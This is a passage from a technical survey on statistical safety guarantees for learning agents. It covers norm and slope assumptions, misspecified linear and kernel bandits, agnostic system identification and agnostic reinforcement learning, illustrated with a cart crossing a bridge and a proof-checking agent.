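| The norm is at most B | Every function that fits the data has a larger norm | No general method yet |
| The length-scale is not too long | The model repeatedly fits new data badly | Choosing a short one and accepting wider bands |
| The slope is at most L | Two nearby measurements differ too much | Physics or a detailed simulation |
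| The noise is at most E | Repeated measurements at one input differ by more than 2E | Sensor specifications and calibration |
| The true norm is a typical draw among the random ones | Hardly possible with a single system | Data from many similar systems |

Measurements can refute most of these assumptions but can't prove any of them. A slope limit is as impossible to prove as a norm, because a function can always be steeper between two measurements than they suggest. But an engineer can judge whether a slope limit is plausible, which they can't do for a norm of 10. For example, someone who knows the cart's weight, tyres and steering can reason about how much its path could shift if it went 0.1 metres per second faster.

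The advantage is greatest for physical dynamics, where limits on forces often imply limits on slopes. It is smaller for a score that depends on running the machine for a long time. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps from a starting value of 1, the state is about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. The score is steepest where the system becomes unstable, so a slope limit based on experience with stable settings may fail there, where the agent needs it.

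Slope limits also require many more measurements as the number of inputs grows. Learning a function to within 0.1 over an input range of 20, with a slope limit of 1 and no noise, takes 100 evenly spaced measurements. With six inputs, a grid with the same spacing needs 100⁶, or a trillion. A valid norm limit can require far fewer, because it rules out many jagged functions that a slope limit allows. So for complex systems, a slope limit is easier to defend but may be too weak to prove anything useful. *Conformal* methods, which calibrate predictions on past errors, also avoid the norm but give a different kind of guarantee.

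LoSBO's slope and noise limits are the best premises of the five for a proof-checking agent with few inputs to take on trust. The agent can verify the rest of the argument in two lines.

All of these methods also assume that f doesn't change. SafeOpt keeps its old intervals, and both SafeOpt and LoSBO keep every input they have ever accepted as safe. If the bridge sags, a speed that was safe last month may no longer be, and neither algorithm would remove it. LoSBO's inequality is easy to repair if someone can defend a limit r on how much the margin falls with each crossing. The checker subtracts r for every crossing since the measurement and recalculates the safe set each time. With r = 0.01 and E = 0.2, a speed with a measured margin of 4 stays certified for the next 380 crossings, after which the cart needs a newer measurement.

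## Linear models that are wrong by a small, known amount

The Gaussian process bound requires the true function to be exactly in the model class. Few engineers believe that their model class meets this requirement. They are more likely to believe that it contains a good approximation, such as a model whose predictions are within 0.01 of the truth for every action. This weaker assumption is called approximate realizability, and the worst-case error of the best model is called the misspecification level, ε. A designer who knows ε can widen the confidence set to allow for it, but often has to widen it by much more than ε, because small errors in the data can add up at an action that the learner hasn't tried.

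### Widening the ridge-regression ellipsoid

Suppose the learner describes each action by a vector x of d numbers, called features. A linear model predicts the outcome as θᵀx, the sum of the features weighted by the entries of θ. The features can be any functions of the action, so a linear model may include the square of the cart's speed. If f(x) is the true outcome, approximate realizability means that some θ* satisfies |f(x) − θ*ᵀx| ≤ ε for every x.

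Ridge regression estimates θ* from n noisy measurements y₁, …, yₙ by

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xₛyₛ, where V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ

and λ is a small positive number that keeps the estimate stable. If ε is 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ, after every number of measurements, θ* is in the ellipsoid

‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β, where β = R √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V / λᵈ)) + S√λ.

Here ‖v‖_V means √(vᵀVv), R bounds the noise as before, and S is an upper bound on the length of θ*. The prediction for an action x is then off by at most β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, which is small if the data contain many similar actions.

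If ε is positive, each measurement also contains a model error eₛ of size at most ε. These errors need not average out, because an action has the same model error every time it is taken. Their effect on the ellipsoid is still easy to bound.

1. The model errors shift the estimate θ̂ by V⁻¹ Σ xₛeₛ.
2. Measured in the norm ‖·‖_V, this shift is at most √(Σ eₛ²), because ridge regression can shrink a vector of errors but never stretch it.
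3. Each eₛ² is at most ε², so the shift is at most ε√n.

Replacing β with β + ε√n therefore restores the guarantee. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, prove a result of this form for robots with learned dynamics. The larger ellipsoid contains θ*, the best-fitting linear model, which still differs from the truth by up to ε. A bound on the true outcome needs one more ε:

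|f(x) − θ̂ᵀx| ≤ (β + ε√n) ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} + ε.

### How an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1

Suppose there are 100 features and f is a safety margin that must not be negative. A hundred of the available actions each have one feature equal to 1, the rest equal to 0, and a true margin of 0.01. Another action has every feature equal to 0.1 and a true margin of −0.01. The model θ = 0 predicts a margin of 0 for every action, so it is never wrong by more than 0.01.

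The learner measures the hundred single-feature actions many times and correctly finds a margin of 0.01 for each, so it sets every entry of θ̂ to 0.01. For the combined action, it predicts a margin of 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The true margin is −0.01, so the action is unsafe and the prediction is off by 0.11. A proposer that maximizes the predicted margin would choose this action.

The following table shows what happens to the bound for the combined action if the learner measures the single-feature actions equally often, with R = 0.1, S = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01:

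| Measurements | Width from β alone | Extra width from ε√n | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With 10,000 measurements, the uncorrected bound is 0.32, which happens to be wide enough to cover the error. After about 110,000 measurements, it is too narrow. A team that tests the uncorrected bound on a small data set could find perfect coverage and then lose it by collecting more data. The full bound never falls below the actual error of 0.11, so in this example the correction is no larger than necessary.

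The 0.10 is ε√d, or 0.01 × √100. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that one can always divide n measurements among the actions so that ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} is at most about √(d/n) for every action. Multiplying this bound by the extra width ε√n gives ε√d, whatever n is.

This requires the freedom to choose which actions to measure. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) note that the best actions to measure lie on the boundary of the smallest ellipsoid around all the feature vectors. These are the most extreme actions, and an agent that has to stay safe may be unable to try them.

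The amplification can be much worse when the data cover only a narrow range of inputs, even with very few features. Suppose the cart's sideways drift is within ε of a straight line in its speed, so d is 2, and the cart has tried only speeds of 0.9 and 1.1. If one measurement is too low by ε and the other too high by ε, the slope of the fitted line is off by 10ε. At a speed of 2, the fitted line is also off by 10ε, and the true drift can differ from the original line by another ε. With ε = 0.5 centimetres, the prediction could be wrong by 5.5 centimetres.

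A proof checker can calculate how much its own data amplify the model errors. These errors change the prediction at x by at most ε Σ |xᵀV⁻¹xₛ|, which is never more than ε√n ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} and is sometimes far less. Suppose ε = 0.01, each action has its own feature, and only 100 of a million measurements are of one particular action. The general formula adds a width of about 1 for that action, but the sum adds only about 0.01, because measurements of the other actions have no effect on its prediction.

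### Is a small error harmless?

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) argued in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a small misspecification error can make learning exponentially harder. The core of their argument is a needle-in-a-haystack problem in which one of k actions earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. A learner without further information has to try (k + 1)/2 actions on average to find the rewarding one.

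We can give each of the k actions a feature vector of length 1 so that any two vectors are nearly at right angles, with an inner product between −ε and ε, as long as d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε². If the reward is at action i, the linear model whose θ equals the feature vector of i predicts 1 for that action and between −ε and ε for every other. So wherever the reward is, some linear model is accurate to within ε. But we can choose the vectors without knowing where the reward is, so they don't help the learner find it. With ε = 0.1 and 11,053 features, there can be a million actions, and the learner needs about 500,000 trials on average to find the reward.

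The problem is just as bad for safety. If the one unusual action causes a disaster instead of earning a reward, an agent that has tried 400,000 actions without harm still can't rule out a disaster at any particular one of the other 600,000. Knowing that a linear model is accurate to within 0.1 doesn't help, because a linear model would be that accurate whichever action caused the disaster.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, responded that earlier work seemed to imply the opposite, that a learner with accurate features finds a good action quickly. They showed that both results are right but apply to different combinations of ε and d. The needle example requires ε√d to be at least √(8 ln k), whereas their own upper bound is useful when ε√d is small. Even uninformative features can give a small error if there are very many of them, so a small error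 shows that the features contain information about the true function only when there are few.

Their note gives a lower bound of order 2ᵈ on the number of trials. Its construction supports a smaller bound, because it allows at most e^(ε²d/8) actions and no learner needs more trials than there are actions. The smaller bound is still exponential in d for fixed ε.

Lattimore and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the loss the learner is willing to accept. In the table, τ is that loss, so the learner must find an action whose reward is within τ of the best. In all four results, rewards are noise-free and the learner may try any action.

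| Result | Conditions | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of Du and colleagues, as Van Roy and Dong restate it | Uninformative features, ε√d ≥ √(8 ln k), τ < 0.5 | about k/2 |
| Upper bound of Van Roy and Dong | ε known, θ* and features of length at most 1, τ ≥ 2ε(1 + √(3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²)))) | at most 3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²)) |
| Lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues | Badly chosen features, enough actions, τ > ε | at least ½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8τ²)) |
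| Upper bound of Lattimore and colleagues | Any features, τ > 2ε(1 + √(2d)) | at most 4d ln(ln d) + 16 |

With 1,000 features, a learner may need 18 trillion trials if τ = 2ε, but it never needs more than about 7,750 if a loss of 92ε is acceptable. So a learner can reach accuracy of order ε√d in relatively few trials, but getting close to ε can take an extremely large number.

For ε = 0.01 and d = 100, the upper bound of Lattimore and colleagues guarantees a loss of about 0.30 after at most 627 trials. This is larger than ε√d = 0.1 because measuring only a few actions adds a factor of √2, and because the procedure can both overrate a bad action and underrate the best one. Van Roy and Dong's bound allows a loss of 0.76, which is of little use when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The lower bounds aren't informative here either, since the one in the third row of the table requires only 11 trials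 at τ = 0.02.

So the papers do not contradict each other. Du and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to representations whose accuracy doesn't pass "certain hard thresholds". The needle example shows that a small ε is not enough, but with 100 features and an ε of 0.01, the concern is an error of 0.1 or 0.3, not exponential difficulty.

The factor √d does not appear in ordinary supervised learning, where a system predicts outcomes for inputs drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Lattimore and colleagues give the average squared error in this setting as roughly d/n + ε², so with enough data the typical error is about ε. In the example with the combined action, predictions for the hundred measured actions are nearly perfect. The error on the combined action would have almost no effect on an average over similar data, but an agent that searches for the action that looks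 best will choose the combined action, so only the error on that action matters.

### Regret with a misspecified model

Lattimore and colleagues also bound regret in a linear bandit with noisy rewards. Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it measures a well-chosen selection of the remaining actions, fits a linear model, and discards the actions that look clearly worse than the best. After n rounds with k actions, the expected regret is at most of order

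√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the usual loss from learning, and its average per round shrinks to zero. The second term grows at least in proportion to n. With ε = 0.01 and d = 100, the bound allows an average loss of order 0.1 per round forever, even ignoring the logarithm. The algorithm doesn't need ε as an input, but a designer who knows ε can remove the factor log n from the second term.

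Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extend this to Gaussian processes. They assume that some function with norm at most B is within ε of the truth everywhere. Their first algorithm replaces the β of the usual bound with

β + ε√t/√λ

after t rounds, which is the ridge-regression correction in different notation. Its regret has the standard terms for a correct model plus a term of order εT√γ_T. The quantity γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy measurements can reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. It plays the role of the number of features. For a linear kernel it is of order d log T, and for a squared exponential kernel with m input variables it is of order (log T)^(m+1).

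Regret of order εT is unavoidable. Suppose the true reward is −ε for every action except one, where it is ε. The zero function is within ε of the true reward and has norm 0. If there are many more actions than rounds, the learner will probably never find the good action and will lose 2ε in every round.

Approximate realizability is much easier to satisfy than exact realizability. Functions in the space of a squared exponential kernel can get as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded interval, so a designer can choose a larger B to get a smaller ε, but has to know values of B and ε that work together. If the true function has a jump, ε can't be made arbitrarily small. For example, if dry friction jumps by 2 newtons, a continuous function misses it by at least 1 newton on one side of the jump, so ε is at least 1 newton however large B is.

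The factor √γ_T can be removed for some kernels. In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, Maran and Szepesvári (2026) obtain regret of order √(γ_n n) + nε, ignoring logarithms, which makes the misspecification term as small as possible. Their algorithm divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate model in each, so an error in one region doesn't spread to the others. It requires the kernel to become simpler on small regions, in the sense that a few components describe almost everything there.

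They also study learning from a fixed data set, where they bound the prediction error instead of regret, which is closer to what a proof-checking agent needs. For some kernels with one input variable, the data amplify ε only by a logarithmic factor. These include periodic versions of common kernels, but an ordinary squared exponential kernel on an interval doesn't automatically qualify. The data must be independent draws from one distribution, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for an action fixed in advance. With an untrusted proposer, the checker would therefore have to divide δ among all the possible actions.

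### Model error in reinforcement learning

Errors can also accumulate over time. Lattimore and colleagues consider a learner that can sample any state and action in a simulator, with features that approximate the long-run value of every policy to within ε. The value of the policy it finds is below that of the best policy by at most a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ (unrelated to γ_T) is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. With ε = 0.01, d = 100 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,000 times the constant. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 100, and the bound is vacuous unless the constant is below 0.1.

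Most papers on reinforcement learning with large model classes handle misspecification by enlarging the confidence set. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) assumes that some function in the class approximates the immediate reward plus the expected future value to within a misspecification level ζ. It uses the same algorithm as in the realizable case, but with a larger β, the parameter that sets the size of the confidence set.

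Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, use a confidence set whose radius has one part for chance and one for bias, both for models of the dynamics and for value functions. They design the set to contain the best approximation in the class. Regret over K episodes is of order (√K + Kζ) times a factor that depends on episode length and the complexity of the class.

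Their ζ is a weaker requirement than a worst-case ε. It limits the average error over the states a policy visits, so the model may be completely wrong in rare states. This relaxation is sensible for regret, because rare states contribute little to the total, but it is bad for a safety proof. If a model of the bridge is exact in 99% of the situations the cart meets and understates the chance of a fall by 0.5 in the remaining 1%, its average error is only 0.005. A checker that treated 0.005 as a limit for every crossing would approve some crossings with a one-in-two chance of a fall.

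Lew and colleagues come closest to the three-step inference. They train a neural network to supply the features, using data from many related systems, such as simulated robots carrying different loads. When the real robot starts to move, their method keeps the features fixed and updates only θ, using a form of ridge regression. A planner then looks for a trajectory that satisfies every constraint for all values of θ in the ellipsoid. If it can't find one that reaches the goal, the robot first makes small, safe movements to learn more.

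Their safety theorem assumes exact realizability, meaning that for every possible load some θ reproduces the dynamics perfectly. An appendix contains the corollary with the enlarged ellipsoid, for models that are wrong by at most Δ. They describe extending the safety theorem to such models as simple but leave it for future work, along with the question of how to find Δ. In the extension, the planner would also have to allow for an additional error of up to Δ at every step, because the ellipsoid covers only the best value of θ. If Δ is 1 centimetre and the errors simply add up, the planned position could be off by half a metre after 50 steps.

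The researchers argue that their experiments show Δ = 0 is a reasonable assumption for expressive models. In the hardware tests, a robot floating on air bearings above a granite table avoided every obstacle. But it failed to reach the goal in several runs, some because the model adapted incorrectly, which they attribute to noisy measurements and differences between the simulation and the real robot. In these runs the robot stayed in a region that they had assumed in advance to be safe under a simple controller. This suggests that Δ was not 0 and that the robot's safety depended partly on prior knowledge of the safe region. They also propose checking realizability by measuring prediction errors on held-out data. This is useful, but it mostly tests typical errors, and Δ has to cover the worst one.

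### When nobody knows ε

Building the enlarged sets requires a value for ε, but several algorithms achieve nearly the same regret without one. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced such an algorithm in 2020 for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information about the situation before each choice. Bogunovic and Krause report that this algorithm combines several bandit algorithms and achieves the optimal regret of order ε√d·T + d√T, ignoring logarithms, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

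Bogunovic and Krause use a related method that runs several copies of their algorithm, each with a different guess for ε. With a million rounds and γ_T = 10, there would be eight copies, with guesses from about 0.32 down to 0.0025. Each guess implies a limit on that copy's regret. In every round the method picks the copy with the lowest current limit, and it drops any copy whose rewards are so far below another's that its limit must be wrong. The method assumes that the situations are independent draws from one distribution.

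The surviving guess is not an estimate of ε, because the method checks only whether a copy earns enough reward. A copy can do that even if its confidence bounds are wrong for actions it never takes. Suppose the copy with a guess of 0.0025 settles on a good speed for the cart, while the model is wrong by 0.5 at some other speed. The copy survives because its regret stays low, but a proof checker that then used 0.0025 as ε could certify the other speed as safe.

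Bogunovic and Krause's main algorithm for a fixed set of actions has the same limitation. It repeatedly discards actions using the ordinary bounds, with no allowance for ε. They call these bounds "hallucinated" because they may not contain the true values. The algorithm may even discard the best action, though they prove that a nearly optimal one always remains. This is enough for low regret, but it gives a checker nothing to use as a premise.

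No algorithm can supply a valid worst-case ε from data alone. Suppose the cart has tried a thousand speeds and its safety margin was exactly on a straight line each time. The margin might be on that line at every speed, in which case ε is 0. It might also be lower by 1 at a single untried speed, in which case ε is 0.5. The data are the same in both cases, so any procedure gives the same ε for both, and a value below 0.5 is wrong in the second case. If the list of actions is finite, the learner could try them all, but then there would be nothing left to predict.

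Data can still show that an assumed ε is too small. If every line misses at least one noise-free measurement by 0.02 or more, then ε is at least 0.02. Van Roy and Dong's algorithm keeps the set of all θ whose errors on past measurements are consistent with ε, and this set can become empty if ε is too small. The ridge-regression ellipsoid, like UCRL2's confidence set, is never empty, so a checker that uses it should separately test whether any θ is consistent with the measurements and ε.

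Random testing gives a weaker assurance. If 3,000 randomly chosen actions all have errors below 0.01, we can be 95% confident that another action chosen the same way has at most a 0.1% chance of an error of 0.01 or more. The test doesn't identify the actions with these larger errors, and an untrusted proposer may well find them.

A limit on how fast the model's error can change would be enough to certify ε. Suppose the difference between the true margin and the model changes by at most 2 centimetres for each metre per second of speed. Measuring this difference every 0.1 metres per second from 0 to 2 takes 21 measurements. Every speed is then within 0.05 metres per second of a measured one, so without measurement noise, the error is at most 0.1 centimetres above the largest one measured. LoSBO's slope limit for the margin itself was 20, which would require 201 measurements for the same precision.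 A good model therefore reduces the number of measurements needed, even though the proof relies on the slope limit. But the cart would have to drive at all of the measured speeds, and some may be unsafe.

The most convincing values of ε come from approximating an equation the engineer already trusts. For example, the force that returns a pendulum to the centre is proportional to the sine of its angle, and a linear model replaces the sine with the angle. For angles up to 0.3 radians, the error is at most 0.3³/6 = 0.0045, which a proof checker can verify. The sine law is still an assumption about the physical pendulum, and it ignores friction and any bend in the rod.

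## Fitting the best available model when none is true

The corrections for linear models require a worst-case error ε, which can't be determined from data alone. Agnostic methods don't need ε. They guarantee a result nearly as good as that of the best model or policy in some class, even if the class doesn't contain the truth. This is often enough for an engineer who wants good performance, but the best member of the class may be unsafe.

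### A good fit to the wrong states

System identification is the process of building a model of a system from observations so that one can design a controller for it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple version that they call Batch. The learner samples states and actions from an exploration distribution, for example by watching an expert. It then picks the model in its class that best fits the observed transitions, and a planner computes a good policy for that model.

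Suppose a skilled operator drives the cart over the bridge and stays in the middle for 99.9% of the recorded steps. The fitted model is exact in the middle but omits a slope near the edge, where its predictions have an L1 error of 1. Its average error on the data is therefore 0.001. The planner, however, finds a shorter route along the edge that is safe according to the model. If the resulting plan keeps the cart near the edge half the time, the model's average error on the states the cart visits is 0.5, or 500 times its error on the data.

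This is likely in practice because a planner that searches for low costs, like the untrusted proposer in the section on verified learners, tends to select regions where sparse data make the model underestimate those costs.

The textbook remedy is to explore so thoroughly that the data cover every way the system can behave. Ross and Bagnell point out that the guarantees for this approach assume realizability. When the model class does not contain the true system, thorough exploration forces the model to fit many states that no sensible policy visits, and a simple model may then fit the important states badly.

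### Fit, plan, collect, refit

Their solution is a loop.

1. Fit a model to all the data collected so far, starting from an initial guess.
2. Compute a good policy for that model.
3. Collect new data from the real system, half from the exploration distribution and half by running the current policy.
4. Add the new data to the old and go back to step 1.

If the plan goes near the edge, half of the next round's data come from where the plan went. The next model will then have a large error on the data unless it accounts for the slope.

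Control engineers had long worked in roughly this way, testing a controller and collecting more data where it failed. Ross and Bagnell turned the practice into an algorithm by extending DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation"), a method for imitating experts. They also added the even split in step 3. Without it, exploration data could become a tiny fraction of the total, and the fitting procedure could produce a model that does well only on the states the current policy visits.

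### The guarantee, term by term

Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π on the real system, and Ĵ(π) its expected total cost according to the model. For the planner's policy π̂ and any comparison policy π′,

J(π̂) − J(π′) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)].

The middle bracket is the *planning error*, the amount by which π′ beats π̂ in the model. It is at most zero if the planner is perfect. The other two brackets come from *model error*. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, each of these two brackets is at most G/2 times the model's average L1 error on the states and actions visited by the policy in that bracket, where G = γ/(1 − γ)².

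The learner measures errors on its data, so the proof has to relate the states that a policy visits to those in the data. Let c(π) be the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often the exploration distribution samples it. This is the *coverage* term, and it is at least 1. In the edge example, c(π̂) is at least 500. If e is the model's average error on the exploration data, its error on the states that π visits is at most c(π)e, so for Batch

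J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planning error + ½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) G e.

Ross and Bagnell show that this bound is tight, meaning that some examples meet it exactly. c(π̂) is the troublesome term because nobody knows in advance which policy the planner will return. Sampling all state-action pairs equally often caps c(π̂) at the number of pairs, but that is still 10,000 with 1,000 states and ten actions.

The loop removes c(π̂). In round n, let eₙ be the current model's average error on the new data, half of which come from the exploration distribution and half from the current policy πₙ. The errors on the states visited by πₙ and π′ then add up to at most 2c(π′)eₙ, so

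J(πₙ) ≤ J(π′) + planning error + c(π′) G eₙ.

One step remains, which is to relate eₙ to the best model in the class. The loop can use any fitting method with the "no-regret" property, which means that over many rounds its models predict the new data nearly as well, on average, as the best single model chosen in hindsight. Write e* for that model's average error on all the data, and r for the shortfall, which goes to zero as the rounds continue. A policy that picks one of π₁, …, π_N at random and follows it then satisfies

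J ≤ J(π′) + average planning error + c(π′) G (e* + r).

The bound doesn't require the true dynamics to be in the model class. If they aren't, e* stays above zero and the bound weakens in proportion to it. The exploration distribution has to cover only good policies, so data from a competent expert may be enough.

In Ross and Bagnell's summary, either the loop finds good policies or no model in the class fits the combined data well. In the second case, the designer knows to look for a better class. Batch gives no such signal, because its model can fit the training data well and still produce a bad policy.

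In practice the signal can be hard to interpret. The learner observes individual next states, not their true probabilities, so it can't measure the L1 error directly and usually maximises the likelihood of the data, which minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the prediction loss also depends on how random the real system is, which is unknown. On the icy footbridge, a model with a constant slip probability of 0.16 would have a high prediction loss, but so would a perfect model of a bridge where slips really were independent.

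The factor G also means that the bound is useful only when the model error is very small. With γ = 0.99, a policy's total cost is at most 100, but G is 9,900. Even with c(π′) = 1, an average L1 error of 0.001 adds 9.9 to the bound. An average divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that the L1 error is at most about 0.014, which adds about 140 and makes the bound vacuous because it exceeds the maximum cost. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) presents two later algorithms with tighter bounds.

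The planning term can also be a problem. Talvitie points out in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* that the guarantee holds only if the planner is close to optimal, which is rare in complex problems.

The loop can also be unsafe, because only executing a plan reveals that it is bad. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence and a policy chosen at random from it, but any single policy could be terrible. The last policy usually performs well, but it has a guarantee only if the distribution of states that successive policies visit converges.

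### Learning to hover

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. One task was to hover despite random forces, and another was to fly a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis four times with its nose pointed at the axis. The learner used linear models, starting from a rough one. One version of the hovering task also had a delay of one time step, which a linear model based on the current state can't represent.

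The researchers compared the loop with Batch using three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired flight path, the flights of an expert controller, and the flights of the same controller with added noise. For hovering, the methods collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, the methods collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. They repeated each experiment 20 times and measured the average total cost of test flights.

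The loop beat Batch on every task with every exploration distribution. On the hovering task, it eventually performed well with all three distributions, whereas Batch did so with only one in each version of the task. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off.

The loop's hovering policy also eventually outperformed the expert controller, even though the expert was derived from the simulator's true equations. The expert relied on a linear approximation of those equations around the ideal hovering position, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position. The loop fitted its linear model to the states that the helicopter actually reached. This helped because, when no available model is true, the best-fitting one depends on where the data come from.

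These results are good evidence that the loop handles moderately wrong models well. They don't measure safety, because the researchers compared average costs and did not report crashes. During training for the hovering task, they also stopped a flight whenever the helicopter strayed too far from its target, assuming it would need to be rescued at that point. Stopping a flight is easy in a simulator, but a real helicopter would need a separate, trustworthy recovery system.

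### One candidate that is closest everywhere

Another way to handle the mismatch is to assume that the same model is best wherever the data come from. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with a list of m candidate models for a system it can't reset. The learner keeps a running total of each model's squared prediction errors. Every so often it picks a model at random, strongly favouring those with small totals, and follows that model's policy, adding random variation to the actions.

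If the true dynamics are among the m candidate models, the regret after N steps is at most of order d(ln N + ln m)/Δ, where d is the number of control inputs and Δ measures how far apart the models are. Muehlebach and colleagues say one can easily relax this assumption, provided a single candidate is closest to the true dynamics at every state and action. Because the bound divides by Δ, that candidate must also be clearly closer than the others for learning to be fast.

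With such a candidate, the cart gets the same answer whether it collects data in the middle of the bridge or at the edge. But the condition is hard to meet, because simplified models usually have different strengths. One helicopter model may be accurate near hover but poor in fast flight, and another may be the reverse. The condition also depends only on how the candidates rank against each other, so a model that is wrong by 20 centimetres everywhere satisfies it if every other model is wrong by at least 30.

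### Competing with a class of policies

Some researchers drop the model class. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call realizability "a fragile assumption that rarely holds in practice". They give the learner a class of policies and require it to find one whose expected reward is within τ of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The class needn't contain a policy that is optimal for the environment.

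The difficulty depends on a quantity called the *spanning capacity* of the policy class. The spanning capacity, C, is the largest number of distinct state-action pairs that the policies in the class can together reach at a single step, over all deterministic environments and all steps.

Suppose the cart has to turn left or right at 20 successive junctions. If the class contains every fixed sequence of turns, and the roads never rejoin, the policies reach 2²⁰ different endpoints, so C is about a million. If each policy instead turns right in a single state and left everywhere else, C is 21, however many states there are.

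Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds on this work and shows that C almost completely determines how many samples the learner needs if it has a simulator that it can start from any state. The learner needs at least order C ln(1/δ)/τ² samples, and order H·C ln(k/δ)/τ² are enough, where H is the number of decisions and k the number of policies. The lower bound comes from the same needle-in-a-haystack problem as for linear models, with routes in place of actions. Without a simulator, the learner may need many more trials even when C is small.

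Expert advice helps when the expert's policy is in the class. If the learner can ask how much reward the expert would expect to earn after taking a given action in a given state, the number of runs and questions it needs no longer depends on C and grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

If the expert's policy is outside the class, this advantage can disappear. Li sketches a proof that the learner may again need a number of samples or questions proportional to C.

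- Every route but one ends on one of a huge number of icy patches, and each patch requires a particular manoeuvre.
- The expert knows the right manoeuvre for every patch. The policies in the cart's class don't, and they succeed on only about half the patches.
- The remaining route avoids the ice, and one policy in the class follows it successfully.

At nearly every junction, the expert rates both turns as perfect because an expert could deliver the parcel either way. The cart can learn from the ratings which one route suits it only if it happens to ask about its last junction. So even perfectly accurate advice can be nearly useless if it assumes skills the learner doesn't have.

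A good exploration distribution isn't enough either. Li constructs environments in which the learner can start from randomly drawn states, with each state at least a sixth as likely as under any policy in the class, but still needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with H. From a quarter of the starting states, the good ones, the right sequence of actions always earns the reward. From another quarter, the decoys, it never does. From the rest, every sequence succeeds half the time. Averaged over random starts, the right sequence therefore succeeds half the time, like every other one. There are so many observations that the learner almost never sees the same one twice, so it can't learn to tell good states from decoys.

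This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, even though their loop also relies on a good exploration distribution. Their bound includes e*, the error of the best model, and Li's learner has no model class. A small class would have a large e* in most of these environments. With a class large enough to contain an accurate model of each environment, r would shrink so slowly that the loop would also need exponentially many trials.

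### A bound that holds and an action that does harm

A more basic problem for a proof-checking agent is that it can take a clearly unsafe action even when an agnostic guarantee holds with small error terms.

Suppose the cart observes the weather each morning and then crosses or waits. Its class contains two models. According to model A, the chance of a fall is always 0.01, and according to model B it is always 0.5. In fact it depends on the weather:

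| Weather | Share of mornings | True chance of a fall | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Gale | 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The loss is 1 for a fall, 0.1 for waiting, because the parcel is late, and 0 for a safe crossing. If the cart crosses every morning to collect data, model A's fall probability is off by 0.0049 on average and model B's by 0.485. The learner therefore chooses model A, under which the best policy is to cross every morning. More rounds of fitting and planning won't change this, because calm mornings outnumber gales by 99 to 1.

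To check the agnostic bound, we start with the ideal policy, which crosses when it is calm and waits in a gale, at an average cost of 0.0109. The planning error is at most zero. Model A's error adds at most 0.0049 for the policy that always crosses and nothing for the ideal policy, which crosses only when model A is exact. The bound is therefore 0.0109 + 0.0049 = 0.0158. The true average cost of always crossing is 0.0149, so the bound holds and the cart is within 0.004 of the ideal policy.

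The policy also does well against the class of policies that the models recommend. Each model recommends either always crossing, which has a loss of 0.0149, or always waiting, which has a loss of 0.1. Always crossing has the lower loss, so its regret relative to this class is zero.

Then a gale starts, and the cart crosses with a 0.5 chance of ending in the water, although the checker's limit is 0.1. If the checker accepted model A as a trusted premise, it would have a valid proof that the chance is 0.01. The agnostic bound would be a true premise, but like the average error limits in the previous section, it doesn't cap the error on any one morning.

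The three-step inference requires a *containment* guarantee, which places the true dynamics inside a set. An agnostic guarantee is *relative*, because it compares the learned model with the other members of a class without establishing how good any of them are. Widening model A's prediction by its worst-case error of 0.49 would restore containment, but the checker would then reject crossing whatever the weather. It would also do so if it required crossing to be safe under both models.

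Changing the penalty for a fall cannot make the cart cross only in calm weather, because neither model distinguishes calm mornings from gales. If the penalty is k instead of 1, the error term in the bound becomes 0.0049k, so the bound gets looser as k grows. For any k below 10, the cart still crosses in a gale, and above 10 it stops crossing altogether, even on calm mornings.

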